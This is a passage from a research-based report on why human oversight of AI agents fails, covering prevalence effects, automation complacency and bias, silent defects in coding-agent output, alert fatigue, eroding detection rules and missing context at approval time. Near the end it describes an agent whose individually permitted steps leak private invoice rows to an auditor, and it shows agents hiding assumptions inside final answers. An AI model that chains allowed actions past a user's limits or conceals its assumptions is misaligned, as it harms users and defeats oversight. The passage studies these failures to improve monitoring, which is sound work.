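Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just learned the job. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the shift in criterion was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices.

Studies in radiology produced conflicting results. A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff thought this made sense because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the participants in their own search study took less than three seconds per display.

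Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the question in a working clinic. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study, describes how they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. The summary reports that the clinic's readers missed 30% of the cancers, while the six radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers.

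The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the two settings also differed in ways other than the base rate. Readers in the special session were taking part in a study, with no waiting patients and no consequences for a false alarm, and either of these could have made them more willing to report cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe explains that 30% isn't the hospital's true miss rate, because the researchers chose the cases for the experiment. He estimates that the rarity of cancer might account for about half of the cases that screening misses.

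Most AI review resembles mammography in how rarely there is a problem to find, and baggage screening in how quickly reviewers work. But AI reviewers usually judge text and have to work out what an action would do. These experiments didn't require anyone to understand a shell command, so their miss rates don't apply to AI review, although the reasons people needed more evidence before flagging a problem probably do.

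### Trust in a machine that has been right

People who already have a machine's answer, unlike those in the search experiments, can rely on it instead of looking for themselves. The standard demonstration of this complacency is *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in whenever the automation failed to correct one.

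Some participants used automation whose reliability stayed constant, while others used automation that switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. The first group caught about a third of the automation's failures, and the second caught about four-fifths. The difference disappeared when participants only had to monitor the engines.

That last result matters for AI agents, because people usually delegate a task so they can do something else in the meantime. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another at first examined an AI's output, but stopped once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Both had moved their attention to where it seemed more useful, and the participants in the flight simulation may have done the same. Neither interviewee's account implies that they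 had become worse at spotting errors.

Modern agents may produce more complacency than that simulator did, because they fail less often and with less warning. But the participants were not professional pilots and had little time to learn how the automation behaved. A programmer who has used an agent for months may know which kinds of tasks it gets wrong.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

A complacent reviewer fails to look at the evidence, while one with automation bias may look at it and follow the machine anyway. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested for this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

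When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the most experienced about 45%. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the rarity of errors is a poor explanation for these results, and the influence of the advice itself is a better one.

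Newer systems write out a diagnostic argument, which gives doctors more to check but also more to be persuaded by. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, so general warnings about its mistakes were evidently not enough. The trial compared correct advice with partly wrong advice, so it can't show whether the second group would have done better with no advice.

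In the heart-recording experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people performed worse with advice from a failing system than without it. None of these experiments measured what happens when a doctor meets one serious error after working with a very reliable system for a year, which is the situation hospitals should worry about most.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues studied agent work that looks right but isn't, a less obvious problem than the clearly dangerous command Anthropic's testers faced. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions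 warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

One task was to add up each customer's charges at a gym. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They were rarely idle in the other 43 cases:

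| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its code or did something similarly general. In five cases, they misread evidence that was on the screen.

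In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so an organisation could not find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. Whether participants felt they had been more thorough than usual was a better sign. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

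The rarity of errors cannot be the main reason participants missed them in this study, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one. Participants did not know these proportions, but after the first three tasks they saw how their code had actually performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but recognised far more defects in the second. Seeing their own code perform badly may have taught them what to look for, or they may have just got better at the tasks.

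When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants in the experiment fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success is enough to undo this.

The evidence for that is thin. The 9.1% comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for task difficulty. But participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure. If the failure had only raised their attention temporarily, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9.1%. The six people may have been unusually weak or unlucky, or a correct result just after a failure may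 have reassured them more than no failure at all. Overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that people may not learn to supervise agents just by using them.

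### Is it rational to check less?

Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed defended their lack of checking. They looked closely at important work and let unimportant work through, because checking everything would cancel the benefit of having an agent. A participant in the experiment likewise explained that the tasks "felt low stakes". On this view, it is unfair to call a reviewer complacent for rarely checking a reliable system, because she is spending her time sensibly.

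A simple rule makes the argument precise. Let p be the chance that an item contains an error, q the chance that an inspection finds it, L the loss if the error gets through and c the cost of an inspection. Inspection pays when

p × q × L > c.

Suppose an AI system makes one serious error in 1,000 items, inspection catches half of these errors, each missed error costs $10,000 and each inspection costs $3 in staff time. The expected benefit of an inspection is 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5, so the organisation should inspect every item. Over 1,000 items, it would spend $3,000 to avoid an expected $5,000 in losses.

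Now suppose the reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus or an unpleasant meeting, but all of the effort. Each inspection is then worth $0.50 to her but still costs her $3, so she does better by approving everything, even though she is alert and knows the exact error rate.

| Case | p | q | Loss to the decision-maker | Benefit of one inspection | Worth $3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
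| Organisation | 0.001 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $5.00 | Yes |
| Reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss | 0.001 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $0.50 | No |
| Organisation, after the AI halves its errors | 0.0005 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $2.50 | No |
| Organisation, with a reviewer who finds few errors | 0.001 | 0.136 | $10,000 | $1.36 | No |

Checking less is therefore sometimes the right choice. The organisation in this example should also stop inspecting every item once the AI makes fewer than six errors in 10,000 items, or if its inspections rarely catch errors. The last row uses the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment, but glancing at a prompt costs much less than $3, and a proper inspection would presumably find more.

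The rule leaves out the cost of false alarms, which makes inspection less worthwhile. It also treats all items alike, which can make inspection look less worthwhile than it is, because few organisations face the same loss from every item. A $3 check that is wasted on a spelling correction may be worth paying for before a change to a payment system, where L might be a hundred times larger.

A strict criterion can be rational for similar reasons. In signal detection theory, the cheapest policy is to refuse an item when the evidence is at least

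[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

times as likely to come from a bad item as from a harmless one. With a base rate of 1% and equal costs, that ratio is 99. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.96 should then refuse so rarely that she catches only about 9% of the dangers. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio is 1 and she should use the neutral criterion, which catches 84%. For a programmer who would lose four hours of work to a wrongly approved reset and two minutes to a needless refusal, a miss costs 120 times as much. She has no good reason to be reluctant to refuse, even though dangerous commands are rare.

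People respond to what is at stake, but imperfectly. In the experiment *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped participants find rare targets, but a target's frequency affected them more than its reward did. Wolfe argues in Scientific American that we have little voluntary control over this, so a screener can't simply decide to search as if bombs were common. If he is right, the stricter criterion is a habit that makes sense in most of life, but people carry it into work where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

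The argument from rational choice also assumes that reviewers can estimate p and q reasonably well. Someone who skips a check because she knows the stakes are low may be making a good decision. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did some extra checking in 65 of 71 cases, and they were usually confident when they had missed the defect. One said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A reviewer who believes this has in effect set p close to zero, and under the rule she should then stop checking even if the loss would be enormous.

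## What happens to human judgment when most alerts are false?

A reviewer who thinks errors almost never happen has little reason to look for them. Alerts are meant to direct the reviewer's attention to the few items that look suspicious. But when real problems are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, and people learn to discount them. The evidence comes mainly from doctors who use prescribing software, nurses who use patient monitors and analysts who watch computer networks for attacks. It is useful for understanding AI review but doesn't measure it directly.

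### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts

How much attention an alert deserves depends partly on its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true. This follows from the base rate p, the detector's detection rate H and its false alarm rate F. Out of N events, pN are bad, and the detector flags HpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags F(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

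PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 events, ten of which are bad, and flags 90% of the bad events and 2% of the harmless ones. It will produce nine true alerts and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990). A reviewer who opens them all will find about 22 false alerts for every true one.

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
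| Catches all ten bad events | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| As in the example, but 100 events are bad | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Catching the last bad event hardly changes the share of alerts that are true. For about half of them to be true, the false alarm rate has to fall to a twentieth of its original value. People who judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare bad events are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson formalised this problem for computer security, and two decades later the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still identifies it as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

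An alert that is probably false can nevertheless be informative. In the example, a flagged event has a 4.3% chance of being bad, while an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.01%. The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × H / F.

Here H / F is 45, so the alert multiplies the odds of a real problem by 45. An approval prompt that appears before every shell command, dangerous or not, has an H and an F of 100%. The ratio is then 1, so the prompt gives the reviewer no reason to think that this command is riskier than any other. She can still stop the command, but she has to work out for herself whether it is dangerous.

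### Crying wolf

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms after many false ones. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) describe it in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, their proposal for managing security alerts aboard submarines. Some of these alerts are caused by the way the system was installed and will never clear. Conklin et al. argue that an operator who has seen this history is rational to start treating the alert display as noise, but that doing so is catastrophic when a real intrusion appears.

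One form of the effect is probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that it may explain how clinicians treat alerts. In the example above, a reviewer who did this would respond to about nine of the 209 alerts. If she couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, she would catch, on average, only about 0.4 of the nine real problems.

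That would be a poor policy by almost any standard. If only the number of correct answers mattered, she should dismiss every alert, which would make her right 95.7% of the time instead of 91.8%. If misses are expensive, she should open every alert. With the figures from the earlier inspection example, opening one costs $3 and has an expected benefit of about $215, so it is well worth doing even when 96% of alerts are false. Ignoring them would need some other justification, such as a much higher cost of checking or a queue too long to finish.

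Real reviewers can read the alerts, so they should do better than someone who picks nine at random, but a history of false alarms may affect how well they judge them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, in which participants judged whether simulated security alarms were real threats. One group had trained on a set in which 52% were real, and another on a set in which 12% were. When both groups then judged alarms of which 32% were real, the first group caught more threats and mistook fewer false alarms for threats. The second group was worse at telling the two apart, perhaps because its members had seen so few real threats during training. Reluctance to report threats can't alone explain the result, since it would have led the second group to mistake fewer false alarms for threats. New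 staff who review mostly false alerts may have the same difficulty, because they get little practice at recognizing real threats.

### Slow responses, unread alerts and silenced alarms

People use "alert fatigue" for several behaviours with different consequences. A nurse who finishes dressing a wound before checking a monitor alarm responds late, which matters only if the patient can't wait. A doctor who closes a warning without reading it misses the information in it. When a ward disables an alarm, nobody receives it, including colleagues who would have responded.

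Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. They also cite evidence that staff respond more slowly to real events as a result. A review of wearable monitors, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient, and sometimes deliberately disabled them. ECRI, an organisation that assesses health technology, ranked alarm hazards first among technology hazards in 2011.

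Each behaviour also leaves different evidence. Delays appear in response times, and a decision made in half a second suggests that nobody read the alert. A silenced alarm has no response time, so a department that silences alarms might seem to have solved its alarm problem when it has only stopped recording it.

Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can also mislead. Some hospital workers interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts, and one explained that staff felt no fatigue because they did not rely on the alerts. By that measure, staff who have given up on an alert system altogether could appear more satisfied with it than those who still rely on it.

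### Prescribing despite the warning

Many prescribing systems display an alert when a doctor's drug order may cause an interaction with another drug, exceed a safe dose or trigger an allergic reaction. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs (2009) recalls leading the project that introduced such a system at a Rotterdam hospital. Doctors complained to her that most of its alerts were useless and admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

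Her 2006 literature review with three colleagues, part of that thesis, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

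Override rates vary widely around these averages, depending on the alert. At one hospital in van der Sijs's review, doctors overrode 90% of all alerts but only 27% of the most serious overdose warnings, so they were evidently still reading some alerts, or at least recognising the important ones. But at another hospital, doctors treating patients with kidney problems overrode 48% of the dose warnings that reviewers had judged to be correct.

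High override rates alone don't show why doctors reject alerts. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The first explanation was cognitive overload, in which too much work or too many uninformative alerts make it hard to pick out the useful ones. The second was habituation to the same alert over months, which they called desensitisation.

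Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. But for each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats 87.9% of the time. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%.

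The finding about workload is limited because Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits per year, and a clinician may see more patients simply because she works more days. They had no information about time pressure or interruptions, so their results don't rule out that a rushed clinician reads less carefully. They also compared clinicians whose patients and habits differ in other ways. Those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what would be expected from overload, and the researchers suspected that some unmeasured difference between patients was responsible.

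The study also did not settle whether people get used to alerts. It had suitable data for only six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for just one, a flu-vaccination reminder, probably because of the season. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to the format before any new reminder appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own data support removing repeated alerts more than changing how alerts look, but trials are needed to test whether removing them improves decisions.

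### Are the alerts bad, or is the judgment?

Doctors often have good reasons to override an alert. A patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years without harm, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the risk. In these cases the drugs do interact, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override technically valid alerts.

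The best-known evidence for this objection comes from two studies by Nanji and colleagues, whose results Poly and colleagues tabulate. Reviewers judged whether overrides were appropriate by comparing them with guidelines and patients' records. In a study of outpatients, they judged 92% of overrides of allergy alerts and 82% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings appropriate, but only 12% of those for drug interactions and 12% of those for kidney-related doses. In the other study, at a teaching hospital, they judged 62% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate.

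Doctors' overrides of allergy alerts were less of a problem than the alerts themselves, but many overrides of drug interaction alerts look like mistakes. The standards for judging overrides are also uncertain. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from none to more than 80%, perhaps partly because the studies used different criteria and examined different sets of alerts.

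An inappropriate override doesn't always harm the patient. In three studies in van der Sijs's review, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. Poly and colleagues nevertheless list both studies as showing that inappropriate overrides increased adverse events. Even a rate of 0.8% would matter in a busy clinic, since it would mean eight preventable events for every 1,000 overrides.

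Separating bad alerts from bad judgment requires assessing the alert and the response independently. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this for 382 alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged whether each alert was relevant and whether the doctor who received it had responded appropriately.

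| Alert | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Could not be judged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts, or 92.9%. In 340 of those cases (96%), the alert was irrelevant and they were right to override it. But they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%). The 96% is a share of overrides and the 54% is a share of relevant alerts, so doctors could be right in nearly all their overrides and still miss most of the alerts that mattered.

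The doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones. Signal detection theory describes this behavior better than either percentage does. It gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7, meaning the doctors could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well, and a criterion (c) of about 0.9, meaning they were reluctant to act on an alert. One would expect that reluctance after a long history of false alerts.

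These numbers are rough because only 28 alerts were relevant. The 95% confidence interval for the share of these that doctors wrongly overrode runs from about 36% to 70%. The reviewers often disagreed at first, and their definition of a relevant alert included whether it had helped the doctor, which could make doctors look better at telling relevant alerts from irrelevant ones than they were. The researchers also chose drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode and left out interaction alerts, so the results don't describe the whole system. Some doctors may not have noticed the alerts, which appeared as text beside the order and required no response.

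The study also found that logs can miss overrides. In many cases where the log showed an accepted alert, the doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. The team's previous study, which used only log data, reported an override rate of 61.9%. Approval logs for AI agents could have a similar gap, since a programmer who refuses a command may later run it herself or approve a slightly different version.

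To find out why its override rate is high, an organisation should have reviewers judge whether each alert in a random sample was valid before they learn how the person responded. It should then compare the override rates for valid and false alerts. If people override nearly all the false alerts and few of the valid ones, the alerts need fixing. If they override both at about the same rate, they are not using the alerts' content. Response times and later outcomes would help to distinguish considered decisions from reflexes.

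Even that sample can't show that false alerts caused the poor judgment, since some people may always have ignored valid alerts. To test for causation, researchers would need to vary the share of false alerts and measure how the same people, or randomly assigned groups, respond to identical valid alerts.

### Ten thousand alerts for one attack

Security operations centres are teams that review signs of possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts at a working centre. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) report in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and that only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. At that rate, about two to thirteen alerts a day would be true. This positive predictive value is more than 400 times lower than in the example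 of 10,000 events.

Many of the other alerts at the centre were not technical errors. In 49% of cases, the detector correctly matched the activity it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. For example, an administrator's tool may do exactly what an attacker's tool would do. Similarly, a drug interaction warning may identify a real interaction but overstate the danger to a patient who has tolerated the drug for years. More accurate pattern matching would not remove these alerts, because the information that separates harmless cases from dangerous ones is outside the pattern.

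Analysts disagree about how much this matters. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites research linking burnout in these centres to workload, too little support from managers and the volume of false positives. But it also cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not regard false positives as a primary problem. They were more concerned about conflicts with their managers, who cared about metrics while the analysts cared about whether their tools were usable. Perhaps the difference lies in how easily each team can dismiss a false alert, since ten thousand alerts with one known cause may take less effort than fifty that each need an investigation.

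Analysts may also recognise false alarms without being able to explain how. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own systems. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. They might have skill that is hard to put into words, or they might have remembered which alarms usually turn out to be false. If they relied on memory, they would probably miss an attack that triggered one of those alarms.

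Analysts can also change the rule that produces the alerts. If a backup program keeps setting off a rule, someone adds an exclusion so that the rule ignores it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when their rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack method.

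An old exclusion may still be needed if the backup program is in use, but some exclusions are easy to exploit. Of those that identified a program by its file path, 64.1% would also apply to a program that an attacker without special privileges had given the right name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that someone has the task of adding an exclusion when the false alerts arrive, but no one is responsible for removing it later. The rules that Claude Code users write to let commands run without approval could accumulate in the same way. A programmer annoyed by the prompts has an immediate reason to allow every Python script, but nothing reminds her to withdraw the permission when she starts a more sensitive project.

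Better rules can reduce the need for exclusions. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused significantly more work if they did not distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones or did not limit repeated alerts. Rules that looked for general signs of malicious behaviour also caused more work, although they are written that way to catch more kinds of attack. The researchers reduced the workload at one centre while maintaining its coverage.

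### When software sorts the alerts

Another approach is to keep all the alerts but use software to rank them for analysts to review. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version that uses fixed rules instead of machine learning. This version scores an alert higher if its type is severe or rare, if many alerts or many different types of alert affect the same computer within a short time, or if the alerts don't recur at regular intervals the way alerts from scheduled tasks do.

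Across eight data sets, the combined rules had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

A score of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of the false alerts still rank above a given true one. Because most alerts are false, that 8% can be a lot of alerts. In a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, an analyst working from the top of the list would on average go through about 1,900 false alerts before reaching a given true one, compared with about 6,700 if the list were sorted by severity and 12,000 if it were in random order. The study didn't test whether analysts make better decisions when the list is in a better order.

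That gap is common in recent work on AI in these centres. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) used a simulation to test its method of presenting an AI's confidence to analysts, and left the experiment with people for later. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues as the only one to follow analysts' use of large language models in a live centre over time. The analysts used the models to make sense of alerts and gather context, not to reach final decisions, and the study advised that AI tools present evidence instead of recommendations. These findings about how analysts work are encouraging, but they don't show how many attacks the analysts catch.

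Suppose an AI system filters the 209 alerts from the earlier example and passes on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer receives about 28 alerts, of which eight are true, so the positive predictive value rises from 4.3% to 29%. But the filter has discarded one of the nine true alerts. If the reviewer would have opened all 209 and judged them correctly, the filter makes the outcome slightly worse. If she uses probability matching and can't tell the alerts apart, it raises the number of bad events she can expect to catch from 0.4 to 2.3. The filter's value therefore depends on how much the false alerts were impairing her response, which a test of the software alone can't measure. The discarded alert is also harder to notice than one she dismissed herself, so Conklin and colleagues propose that the system keep everything it handles alone for later audit and regularly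 send some of it to a person.

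## What can a reviewer not see when shown only the next step or the final result?

Even when good filtering brings the right item to the top of a reviewer's queue, the item itself may not show whether the action is safe. The safety of the `git reset --hard` command, for example, depended on the state of the files and what had happened that morning. This loss of surrounding facts (context collapse) is common with AI agents because they work through many steps and ask a person about only a few. The reviewer sees the next action or the finished result, but she was usually doing something else during the earlier steps.

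### Why it is hard to judge work you didn't do

Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with complex systems, treats the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) as levels. For the programmer, the first level is noticing the list of unrecorded files. The second is realising that the reset will act on them and that no other copy exists. The third is foreseeing that her colleague will open the project after lunch and find his edits gone. An approval prompt helps mainly with the first level, so she can read it correctly and still not understand what she is approving.

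In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied what happens to this awareness when a machine does the work. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, and examined how people coped when it failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who supervise an automated system become less able to take over from it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system ran. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

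If they are right, a supervisor can pay attention throughout and still understand less than someone doing the task. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for the problem itself, because boredom and complacency can also reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later simulation study with 30 people, found that automation helped people most when it carried out actions for them, which is what people want from AI agents. But this also made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

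Software developers describe a similar problem with AI agents, although neither experiment involved an agent, and a programmer who wrote the original code knows far more about her project than a volunteer knows about a simulated task. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organised in order to make a tiny change, such as a different font size. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Developers also had to start their review again after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might have changed others.

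### Coming back after doing something else

People often leave agents running, so they review the work after an interruption. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company as they supervised three tasks at once. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Participants liked having summaries and screenshots to come back to, but many found the record long and repetitive. One said that if he didn't check something immediately, it was hard to go back.

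In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked about it and the other because he happened to be watching at the time.

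The study had no comparison group that worked on one task at a time, so it can't show how many of these errors came from the interruptions. It does show how an assumption becomes hidden. Someone watching the agent work could see it choose to estimate the price, but the final answer includes that estimate in a total that looks just like a correct one.

A colleague who takes over the review is probably in a worse position than the person who started the task, because he has only what she or the agent wrote down and can't draw on her memory of what she wanted. None of these studies tested such a handover, but the plant operators in Bainbridge's paper who arrived early to get a feel for the process were trying to solve the same problem. Missing context can also affect people who never see the agent. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read and approved every line of an agent's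 code because others in his company made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how it worked.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* points out that an agent working in a spreadsheet records each decision directly in the cells, so users can't examine its assumptions before an error spreads. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters. Reviewing each action beforehand avoids the delay, but the reviewer may still receive the wrong evidence.

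### When every step is allowed but the result isn't

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request that looks harmless at the moment of approval. A user asks an agent to reconcile a set of supplier invoices and says that only the totals may go to the external auditor. The agent reads the invoices, as the task requires, then copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Copying the rows sends nothing outside the company. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

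An agent asks to email a file to an auditor. The user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who checks only these details will find nothing wrong. But the file contains rows that the user wanted to keep private, and the auditor will receive them if the reviewer approves. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

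To expose cumulative violations, the researchers built a monitor that records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's description. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor gives it the combined history of everything the agent read to make it:

sources of new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

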